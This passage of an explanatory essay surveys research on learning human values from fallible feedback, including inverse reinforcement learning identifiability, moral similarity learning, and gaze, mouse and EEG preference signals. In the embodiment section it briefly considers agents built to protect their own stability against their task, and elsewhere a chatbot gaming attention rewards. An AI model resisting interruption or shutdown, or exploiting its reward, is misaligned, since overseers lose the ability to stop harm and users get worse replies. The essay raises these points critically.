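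A harder problem is finding tasks with known goals. A chess player presumably wants to win, so her losing moves are mistakes. Researchers could study how slow motion distorts judgments of intent by filming actors told to bump into someone either on purpose or by accident. That would show how often viewers misread intent, but not how much intent should count when they assign blame. The method also assumes that people plan the same way across tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption because people may have different biases in different areas.

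### Asking people to correct themselves

A developer could instead tell the juror about the slow-motion effect and ask whether she stands by her verdict. If most jurors then withdrew the extra blame, the developer would have good reason to treat it as an error. This method also rests on a normative assumption, that people's informed second thoughts are closer to their values than their first reactions. Many people would accept that assumption, and the method has the advantage of letting the juror decide what counts as a mistake.

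Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that this settles the matter, because people's opinions of their own rationality also vary. They cite a 1974 study of a well-known puzzle about gambles, in which people disagreed about the rational choice and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions can change what people say about their values. In the choice-blindness experiments, many participants also defended opinions that the researchers had reversed.

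These findings show that one round of reflection is not enough. Reflection can still help, because people sometimes change their minds in response to a good argument. A correction deserves more trust if the person makes it on several occasions, with the questions in different orders, and after hearing the best case on each side. Some people will still disagree after that, and their disagreement may be about values.

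A system that only watches what people do may be unable to find out whether they need correcting. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, studied a person who repeatedly chooses among options that either succeed or fail, while an observer sees her choices but not the results. Suppose she perceives a real success as a success with probability u, and a real failure as a success with probability v. An option that succeeds with probability μ then seems to her to succeed with probability:

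ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

For example, a restaurant may serve a diner a good meal on half of her visits. If she recognizes every good meal but mistakes 40 percent of the bad ones for good, the restaurant seems good to her 70 percent of the time (0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5). Her choices will follow the same pattern as those of an accurate diner whose restaurant is good on 70 percent of visits. Biechy and colleagues proved that an observer cannot tell the two diners apart, however long they watch.

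An observer who can interfere may do better. Biechy and colleagues consider one who makes the same option fail many times in a row. An accurate person gives up on the option, but a person with confirmation bias, who discounts bad news about things she already trusts, keeps going back. Biechy and colleagues proved that a limited number of forced failures can distinguish the two if the biased person is already confident enough in the option. The test does not always work for the simpler bias in the formula. If v is zero, for instance, both people recognize every forced failure, so the test can't distinguish them. No one yet knows whether an observer could detect confirmation bias by watching alone.

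Deliberately giving people bad results would be hard to justify outside an experiment. And the test measures only how accurately a person perceives success, because the model assumes that she wants to succeed.

### Do values have few dimensions?

Yudkowsky argued on Arbital that human values are complex, so a system would need many examples to learn them. In *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, Zarncke suggests that the task may be more manageable because evolution had to steer behavior through only a few channels in the brain. If so, people's values may vary along few dimensions, and their inconsistency may be a by-product of compressing them into those channels.

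Zarncke supports this with a formula by the computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng. It gives a number m of demonstrations that is enough to learn from a skilled person:

m ≥ (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) × ln(2k/δ)

Here k is the number of features that make up the reward, ε is the acceptable error and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. The discount factor γ sets how much each step counts compared with the one before it, so a value close to 1 means that the distant future matters. With ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, the formula gives these results:

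| Discount factor | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (about 10 steps ahead) | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| 0.99 (about 100 steps ahead) | 120 million | 21 billion |

Having 10 features instead of 1,000 reduces the number of demonstrations by a factor of about 180, which Zarncke rounds to 200. Zarncke concludes that complex values would be hopeless to learn if they required 20 billion demonstrations. But the formula gives a sufficient number, and a learner might need far fewer. It also assumes that the features are known in advance. Most importantly, it guarantees only that the system performs about as well as the person it learned from, and a system could do that by copying her mistakes.

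Zarncke also cites evidence from AI models, including a finding that four components of a model's internal activity reproduced nearly the whole effect of preference training. A commenter objected that a direction inside a model has meaning only because of everything else the model has learned, so it isn't a short description of goodness. For example, the model probably has only a few directions for "elephant" too, but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it a single number.

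This objection seems right, but a concept that takes an enormous amount of data to learn may take very little to adjust afterward, as with the vision models in the odd-one-out experiments. Even if human values are as complex as Yudkowsky thinks, a language model already trained on text about them could therefore need few new examples.

Zarncke proposes training models on more and more comparisons to see when their predictions stop improving, which researchers could do with existing methods. If values have about 10 dimensions, most of the improvement should come from roughly the first 150 comparisons. This result would be useful, but it would not separate values from errors, because a preference for long replies is also a dimension along which raters' choices vary.

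### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

All these methods rely on a model of how people choose, and the model is never exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a complete account of how preferences lead to behavior would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. So it matters whether a small error in the model causes a small or a large error in the inferred values.

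Hong and colleagues proved that, for any set of observed actions, a person could behave almost exactly as the learner assumes and still have a true reward far from the one it infers. The squared distance between the two rewards can be more than half the largest possible. This result applies when actions vary continuously, like the force on a joystick. It also requires the person's behavior to differ from the model at precisely the actions the learner happened to observe, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

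They also proved a more hopeful result:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

D is the average difference between the person's actual behavior and the model's predictions over the situations she encounters. The constant c measures how sharply her behavior distinguishes one reward from another. Halving D halves the limit on the error, so a better model of her psychology leads to better inferences.

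This result requires that only one reward fits the data best and that behavior responds to the reward in a regular way, which mathematicians call strong log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never lead her to choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that breaks the second condition.

Their experiments fit the hopeful result. In one, ten people played a game that involved landing a spacecraft on a pad. Players often misjudged gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed skillful flying could misjudge where they were trying to land. Its error shrank steadily as the researchers made its model of the players more realistic. But the learner had to infer only one number, the position of the pad, and human values presumably involve many more.

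Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They criticize Hong and colleagues for assuming a unique best reward, which real data rarely provide, and for measuring errors in a way that can make opposite rewards look similar. Their own measure, which runs from 0 to 1, compares how two rewards rank possible courses of action. A distance of 0.5 means that the rewards are almost unrelated.

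By this measure, a learner that is wrong about the person's discount factor cannot guarantee an error below 0.5, however small its mistake. For example, suppose the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.90, and we add to its estimate of her rewards a bonus of 900 points for entering a certain room and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it on the next step. The learner discounts the later penalty to 900, so the two cancel, and it cannot rule out this addition from her behavior. But if her real discount factor is 0.89, the penalty counts as only 890, and visiting the room seems to be worth 10 points. With a bonus and penalty a thousand times larger, the error would be 10,000 points, enough to outweigh everything she really cares about.

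Estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely, so errors of this kind are hard to avoid. Skalse and Abate proved a similar result for a learner that is slightly wrong about what an action will lead to. Another of their results concerns small differences in behavior, which can occur between people with opposite preferences. Under the logistic formula, someone who prefers one option by 0.01 chooses it 50.25 percent of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75 percent.

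These are worst-case results, and they depend on allowing almost any reward function. Ruling out strange rewards, such as huge bonuses and penalties that nearly cancel, might avoid some of these results, but the developer would have to be sure that the person's real values weren't ruled out too. Skalse and Abate also say that a less demanding measure of error might allow weaker guarantees. Their results are compatible with those of Hong and colleagues, who show what is possible under favorable conditions, because Skalse and Abate show only that success isn't guaranteed without such conditions.

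The results about discounting and consequences concern learning from actions over time, so they apply less directly to raters who compare two finished replies. One of Skalse and Abate's positive results is closer to RLHF. In the standard model of a person who makes random errors, a learner can be completely wrong about how random the errors are and still rank the options correctly.

A consistent bias is more dangerous than random error, but a learner that understands the bias can make use of it. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) describe a person who could collect one of two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away, so her behavior does not show which reward she prefers. An over-optimistic person heads for the larger one. A learner that knows she is over-optimistic can tell from this which reward she prefers, but one that assumes she is rational may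 conclude that she wants it enough to risk falling in.

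## Ways to give the learner the missing information

Besides giving a learner an accurate account of people's biases, developers could give it human-like concepts, train it on people's sensory ratings, record raters' bodily responses as well as their choices, build something like a body into the system, or change what they ask raters to do. Researchers have tested some of these remedies on small problems, but others are still mostly proposals.

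### Learning from what people find similar

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) argue that a system that groups things as people do will learn human values faster and do less harm along the way, because it can apply what it learns about one act to similar acts. For example, a household robot scolded for stealing candy can learn that stealing money is also wrong if it regards the two thefts as alike. If it treats every act as unrelated to the others, it will have to steal money to find that out.

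They tested this with 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper" and "Wear a scary costume to the costume party". Twenty people rated how moral each action was, from 0 to 100, and others rated how similar the actions were to one another. The learner received a fixed table of similarities, which came from either people or a language model. On each of 1,000 turns, it chose one of ten actions and received a reward close to that action's average human rating. This is a bandit task, in which a learner discovers how good an option is only by trying it. Only 25 of the actions were available during learning. The researchers then tested the learner on the other 25 without further feedback.

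A simple case shows what they expected. Suppose the learner knows the scores y₁ and y₂ of two actions and has to predict the score of a new one:

predicted score = g(y₁ + y₂) / (1 + p)

Here g is the new action's similarity to each known action, and p is the known actions' similarity to each other. Suppose two known thefts score −2 and −1 on a scale where 0 is neutral. If g is 0.6 and p is 0.5, the learner predicts −1.2 for a new theft. If it underestimates g by 0.4, the prediction rises to −0.4, which makes the theft seem almost acceptable. If it underestimates p by 0.4 instead, the prediction is −1.6, which is still clearly bad. So the learner most needs to see how new actions resemble familiar ones.

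In more than 2,300 simulated runs, rewards fell and immoral actions increased as the similarity table became less accurate. When the table was inaccurate enough, a standard method that used no table and learned about each action separately did better.

With the real human ratings, Wynn and colleagues compared tables from about 20 language models. The similarities in these tables correlated with people's at 0.06 to 0.40. Models with more human-like tables earned higher moral scores, with a correlation of 0.36 during learning and 0.63 on the new actions. They also chose fewer immoral new actions (a correlation of −0.69). During learning, they chose slightly more actions that people had rated below 50, but the extra ones were rated just under 50, and seriously immoral choices became rarer. Results were similar for most of the nine other qualities the researchers tested, including fairness and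 honesty. The main exception was how difficult an action is, perhaps because people differ so much in what they find hard.

A control experiment compared the human similarity table with one that treated actions as alike if their descriptions were about equally long.

| Similarity table | Average moral score while learning | Immoral choices in 1,000 turns | Average moral score on new actions | Immoral choices among new actions |
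|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgments | 80.0 | 38 | 71.3 | 18 |
| Length of description | 44.1 | 594 | 51.6 | 438 |

Length has nothing to do with morality, so this comparison shows only that a very bad way of grouping actions makes the results much worse. Better evidence comes from an experiment that gradually moved each language model's table toward the human one, and this improved the results for every model.

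The evidence is limited to 50 sentences and to average ratings from English speakers in the United States. People may also have rated two actions as similar partly because both seemed wrong. If so, the human ratings already contained some of the moral information the learner was supposed to discover. When Wynn and colleagues gave nine chat models the same task, even the worst averaged fewer than three immoral choices per run, so the task was too easy to show whether more human-like concepts would help such models with harder moral questions. The method, like Google DeepMind's repair of vision models, organizes what a learner can already represent, so it cannot supply a feeling that the learner has no information about.

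### Training on sensory ratings

Developers can also train a model directly on what people report about their senses. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They used ratings of 2,358 English words on 11 dimensions, covering the senses, sensations inside the body, and movements of body parts such as the hand and mouth. In a typical prompt, the model had to rate from 0 to 5 how strongly people experience an apple by seeing it. They also trained a separate copy on Dutch ratings, which covered the senses but not movement.

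They then had the models rate 1,572 other words and measured how closely the similarities between words in the models' ratings matched those in people's ratings. A perfect match would score 1.

| Training | English words, senses and movement | Dutch words, senses only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| English ratings | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Dutch ratings | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Learning in one language evidently carried over to the other. Training on the Dutch ratings even improved the match for movement, from 0.11 to 0.35. The match for taste improved less than for most dimensions, probably because most words have almost nothing to do with taste and so gave the model little to learn from.

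Transfer between tasks was much weaker. Wu and colleagues trained another copy on 800 multiple-choice questions about sensory knowledge and asked it to rate words. It did no better than the untrained model on 5 of the 11 dimensions. For touch, its correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.32 to 0.53, compared with 0.83 for the copy trained on English ratings.

This is discouraging for value learning. A developer wants a chatbot's knowledge of pain or embarrassment to affect how it writes to people, and writing to people is less like a rating task than a multiple-choice quiz is. Some newer models already predict sensory ratings well without special training, so improving those predictions may not be enough to close the grounding gap described earlier.

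Wu and colleagues suggest training on brain recordings to avoid depending on one task. *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (2024) describes an earlier attempt with moral judgments, in which researchers trained language models on brain scans of people considering moral scenarios. Adding the scans did not make the models more accurate on ETHICS, a standard set of moral questions, than training on ETHICS alone. It also did not significantly improve the match between the models and the brain. Noisy data could explain the failure, so it does not rule out the idea, but there is little evidence so far that brain scans can teach a model moral distinctions that it cannot learn from text.

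### Watching people read

Gaze and mouse movements are much easier to record than brain activity. They could be useful because only 1 to 3 percent of users rate chatbot replies, according to figures cited in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had 59 online workers chat with language models about topics they chose. Ten times a second, a website recorded the mouse's position and used the worker's webcam to estimate where they were looking. In 695 comparisons, workers saw two replies side by side and said which they preferred. The researchers then used programs to try to predict these choices.

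| Information used | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Text of the replies | 55.5% |
| Gaze, without the mouse | 60.9% |
| Mouse, without gaze | 62.7% |
| Gaze and mouse | 64.2% |

People tended to spend longer on replies they liked and to read further into them. The best result is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers selected the 50 most useful measurements using all the comparisons, including those they later tested on. When the program used every measurement instead, it was right 60.7 percent of the time.

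Chang and colleagues then used the predicted choices to train eight small language models, and had GPT-4.1-mini score the replies from 1 to 10. Predictions from the text alone raised the average score by 0.12 points. Predictions that used mouse data but not gaze raised it by 0.35, while adding gaze reduced the gain to 0.19. Gaze had improved the predictions but made the trained models worse, probably because the webcam data was noisy. Training on the workers' stated choices raised the score by only 0.11. The training method could give extra weight to confident predictions, but the workers had not said how confident they were, so this comparison doesn't show that mouse data reveals people's preferences better than their stated choices do.

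Because the programs were learning to predict stated choices, the study shows that mouse movements can partly replace a missing label, but not that they reveal anything the label leaves out. Gaze may add to the label when it reveals how sure someone is. Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and Bai (2026), in *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, tracked the eyes of 30 people through 1,800 trials. Gaze predicted people's choices with 68 percent accuracy and whether they were confident with 66 percent accuracy. Unsure people looked back and forth between the images more often. A developer could use this sign of uncertainty to give close calls less weight.

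Another approach doesn't require tracking the raters' eyes. In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) used a program to predict how people would read each reply, and gave its predictions to a preference model along with the text. They report accuracy gains of more than 10 percent. The improvement is useful, but it comes from a prior about how people usually read, not from anything the raters felt, since the program's only input was the text.

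Eye tracking seems to be subject to human biases, although Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also write that, unlike explicit feedback, it is not. In the webcam data, Chang and colleagues found that people read the left-hand reply faster than the right-hand one and concentrated on different parts of the two. Position affected people's gaze, much as it affected which pair of stockings shoppers chose.

### Reading satisfaction from the brain

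Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity from the scalp. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) recorded EEG while ten healthy people judged whether 130 AI-generated images satisfied them. The best program distinguished satisfaction from dissatisfaction with 80.7 percent accuracy, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. It used recordings that ended 0.3 seconds before people pressed a button, so that it would not simply detect the finger movement.

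Participants rated each image twice in a row, and the researchers discarded trials in which the answer changed. The 80.7 percent figure therefore applies only to judgments that people were sure enough to repeat. Hidden influences probably matter most when people are less sure.

The researchers also used the EEG signal to improve images. When it indicated dissatisfaction, an AI model rewrote the prompt and the image generator made a new image. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the share of images that satisfied people rose from 65 to 92 percent. But the researchers compared the final images only with the first ones, and generating more images would help even without a brain signal. If every attempt had an independent 65 percent chance of success, 88 percent of people would get a satisfactory image within two attempts and 96 percent within three. A "try again" button might work as well for people who can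 press one. Zhang and colleagues designed the system for people who can't easily do so, such as those with advanced motor neuron disease, but they haven't yet tested it with this group.

Robotics researchers have used a different signal, which the brain produces when a person sees a mistake. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) notes that this response is automatic, so people can give feedback without interrupting the robot. However, many such systems need calibration for each user.

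*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) added a penalty to a robot's reward when a program detected this signal. The robot succeeded in 22 percent of attempts without the signal, 37 percent with the signal at a moderate weight, and 14 percent at the highest weight tested. Results varied so much between runs that the size of the benefit is uncertain, but the drop at the highest weight suggests that a developer who relies too heavily on such a signal can make the robot perform worse.

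### Arousal is not approval

A bodily signal is often better evidence that someone reacted than that she liked what she saw. Skin conductance, for example, can rise with either fear or excitement. Similarly, a user might reread a cruel reply because it hurt her. A chatbot rewarded for holding people's attention could learn to write replies that are upsetting or hard to follow.

Chang and colleagues reduced this risk by fitting their program to people's stated preferences instead of rewarding reading time directly. The models trained on mouse data also wrote shorter replies than before, so there was no sign that they had learned to keep people reading. But this was only one round of training, and a system that keeps adapting to the signal may eventually produce replies that people read closely but dislike. Developers would have to keep collecting people's explicit choices to notice this.

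Even an accurate reading of someone's reaction does not show whether she endorses it. A rater may flinch at a photograph of a man with severe burns yet firmly believe that he should get the job he applied for. A learner that gave the flinch more weight than her answer would get her values wrong. But if she called a reply harmless and looked distressed while reading it, her reaction might be worth considering. A recording of her reactions cannot distinguish these cases on its own, though it might help a developer decide when to ask her another question.

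People have much less control over their eyes and brain activity than over what they say about themselves. Chang and colleagues warn that their findings could encourage companies to track people's mouse or eye movements without consent. They also expect future assistants to use facial expressions and gestures. Zhang and colleagues call for consent, encryption and safeguards against decoding private thoughts or feelings. These protections matter for paid raters too, because a worker who needs the job may not feel free to refuse a camera.

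### Starting from human motives

Developers could instead give the learner a better prior about what people want. The physician Gopal Sarma and two colleagues proposed drawing this prior from neuropsychology, which they define broadly as the study of how psychological functions depend on the brain. In Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, they suggest that human values may have three sources:

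- motives that all mammals share, such as fear, rage, play, curiosity and care for others;
- human forms of these motives, such as belonging to a group, giving gifts and telling stories;
- the results of thousands of years of human thought and culture.

A system that began with this outline could refine it by observing people. As in the bandit task, a better starting point should let the system learn from fewer examples and so make fewer harmful mistakes. Sarma and colleagues also propose simulating simple animals, beginning with a worm that has only 302 neurons. Researchers could then study, for example, why some animals are more prone to addiction, which resembles an AI system exploiting a flaw in its reward.

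One weakness of this plan is that the findings it relies on may not replicate. The same team's earlier paper, *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (Sarma, Hay and Safron, 2017), called for researchers to identify the most important findings about human values and replicate them before anyone built AI systems on them. Judging by the disgust replications, a prior based on the original bitter-drink experiment would have made the effect of disgust about ten times too large.

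Some disagreements will remain even if every experiment replicates. Sarma and colleagues point out that psychologists still dispute whether emotions come from inherited programs or are mostly constructed through social life. A system that starts with a list of mammalian emotions assumes the first view. This may do little harm if the system can revise the list, but a strong prior could lead it to misread people who don't fit the list.

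### Internal embodiment

A more ambitious proposal would give the system internal states of its own. In *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) distinguish acting in the world (external embodiment) from continuously tracking one's own condition (internal embodiment), as people do when they notice that they are hungry, tired or too hot. Robots already have some external embodiment, but the researchers say that nobody has yet given language models internal embodiment in the biological sense.

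A version of the paper appeared in the journal *Neuron* in 2026. According to UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual 'body'*, the internal states could be lasting signals of uncertainty, confidence or processing load that affect what the system does, and would not have to copy biology. The researchers think a system without such internal states has no reason of its own to avoid overconfident mistakes or resist manipulation. Their proposed tests include a simulated world in which an agent must keep its energy and temperature stable, and another in which one agent's condition affects the other's.

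The best-known example in the paper is weak evidence for the proposal. The researchers showed AI models a few dots placed like the joints of a human body. One model labeled the dots a constellation, and even the better models failed when the picture was rotated by 20 degrees. The researchers attribute people's ability to recognize the figure to bodily experience. But they also report that newborns, who have hardly any experience of walking, recognize such figures. Newer models, which also lack bodies, did much better than older ones on the upright picture, so the remaining failures may have more to do with visual training than with the lack of hunger or fatigue.

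The proposal also combines a system's knowledge of itself with knowledge about people. A system that tracks its own uncertainty may know when to ask for help, which would be valuable. But it can't tell from its processing load whether a user feels sick or humiliated. It needs information about people for that, however much it knows about itself.

The main objection is that a system with something like a body need not share human values. A cat, for example, monitors its hunger and fatigue without acquiring human values. Sarma and colleagues start from a related idea, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, according to which an agent's intelligence and goals can vary independently. They respond that designers could deliberately link the two. In that case, the safety would come from the goals the designers chose.

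Kadambi and colleagues cite a finding that supports this point. In one set of experiments, artificial agents helped each other only when the researchers had linked their internal states. Suppose an agent tries to minimize this quantity:

discomfort = own hunger + w × other agent's hunger

If the agent shares its food, its own hunger rises by 1 and the other agent's falls by 4. With w at 0, sharing increases its discomfort by 1, so it keeps the food. With w at 0.5, sharing reduces its discomfort by 1, so it shares. The simulated body is the same in both cases, so the agent's kindness depends on w, which someone has to set or the agent has to learn.

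Some internal drives could make a system less safe. In one of the proposed tests, agents would have to protect their own stability even when this conflicted with their assigned task. That is sensible for an animal, but people may need to interrupt or shut down an AI system that is doing harm. According to USC Chan, the University of Southern California division where two of the researchers work, the researchers expect internal embodiment to favor empathic responses over antisocial ones. The experiments with linked agents suggest that this would require concern for others as well as self-regulation. The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?* recommends that researchers copy only the abilities that make AI safer, because not everything about humans is safe.

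### Asking raters better questions

One simpler change developers can make is to show raters more. Photographs predicted people's moral ratings better than captions did, so a rater who sees only a caption may be judging a different event. The learner needs the same material as the raters. If raters watch a video of a shove and the preference model receives a transcript, everything that only the video shows becomes hidden context. For chatbots, a developer could have people judge replies to their own questions, as Chang and colleagues did, or let raters see how the user responded. Richer material can also introduce new errors, such as the influence of slow motion on judgments of intent.

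Another change is to ask each rater the same question twice. Suppose one rater picks warm replies 90 percent of the time and another has no preference. If each rater's two answers are independent, the first will repeat her choice 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²) and the second 50 percent of the time. A single repetition reveals little, but over 20 repeated comparisons, the first rater would be expected to give about 16 matching answers and the second 10. Switching the order of the replies would also expose a rater who always picks the one on the right.

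The interval between ratings also matters. Zhang and colleagues asked for the second rating at once, which can catch a slip of the finger but not a bad mood. A developer who repeated some comparisons at the start and end of a shift could detect an effect of tiredness, but would still have to decide which answer to learn from. Repeating every comparison would halve the number of different comparisons a fixed budget could pay for, so it makes sense to repeat only a sample. Discarding every inconsistent answer would also be a mistake, since some pairs really are close and a preference model should learn that.

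Raters could also deliberate before making a final choice, as the juror might after learning about the slow-motion effect. Deliberation takes time, and it may favor considerations that are easy to put into words. A rater who has to think through her choice might give more weight to accuracy and organization and less to a warmth she can't explain. Recording a quick choice as well as the considered one would show whether raters tended to prefer warm replies at first and reject them after deliberating. If so, the developer would have to find out whether the raters had corrected a mistake or talked themselves out of something they cared about.
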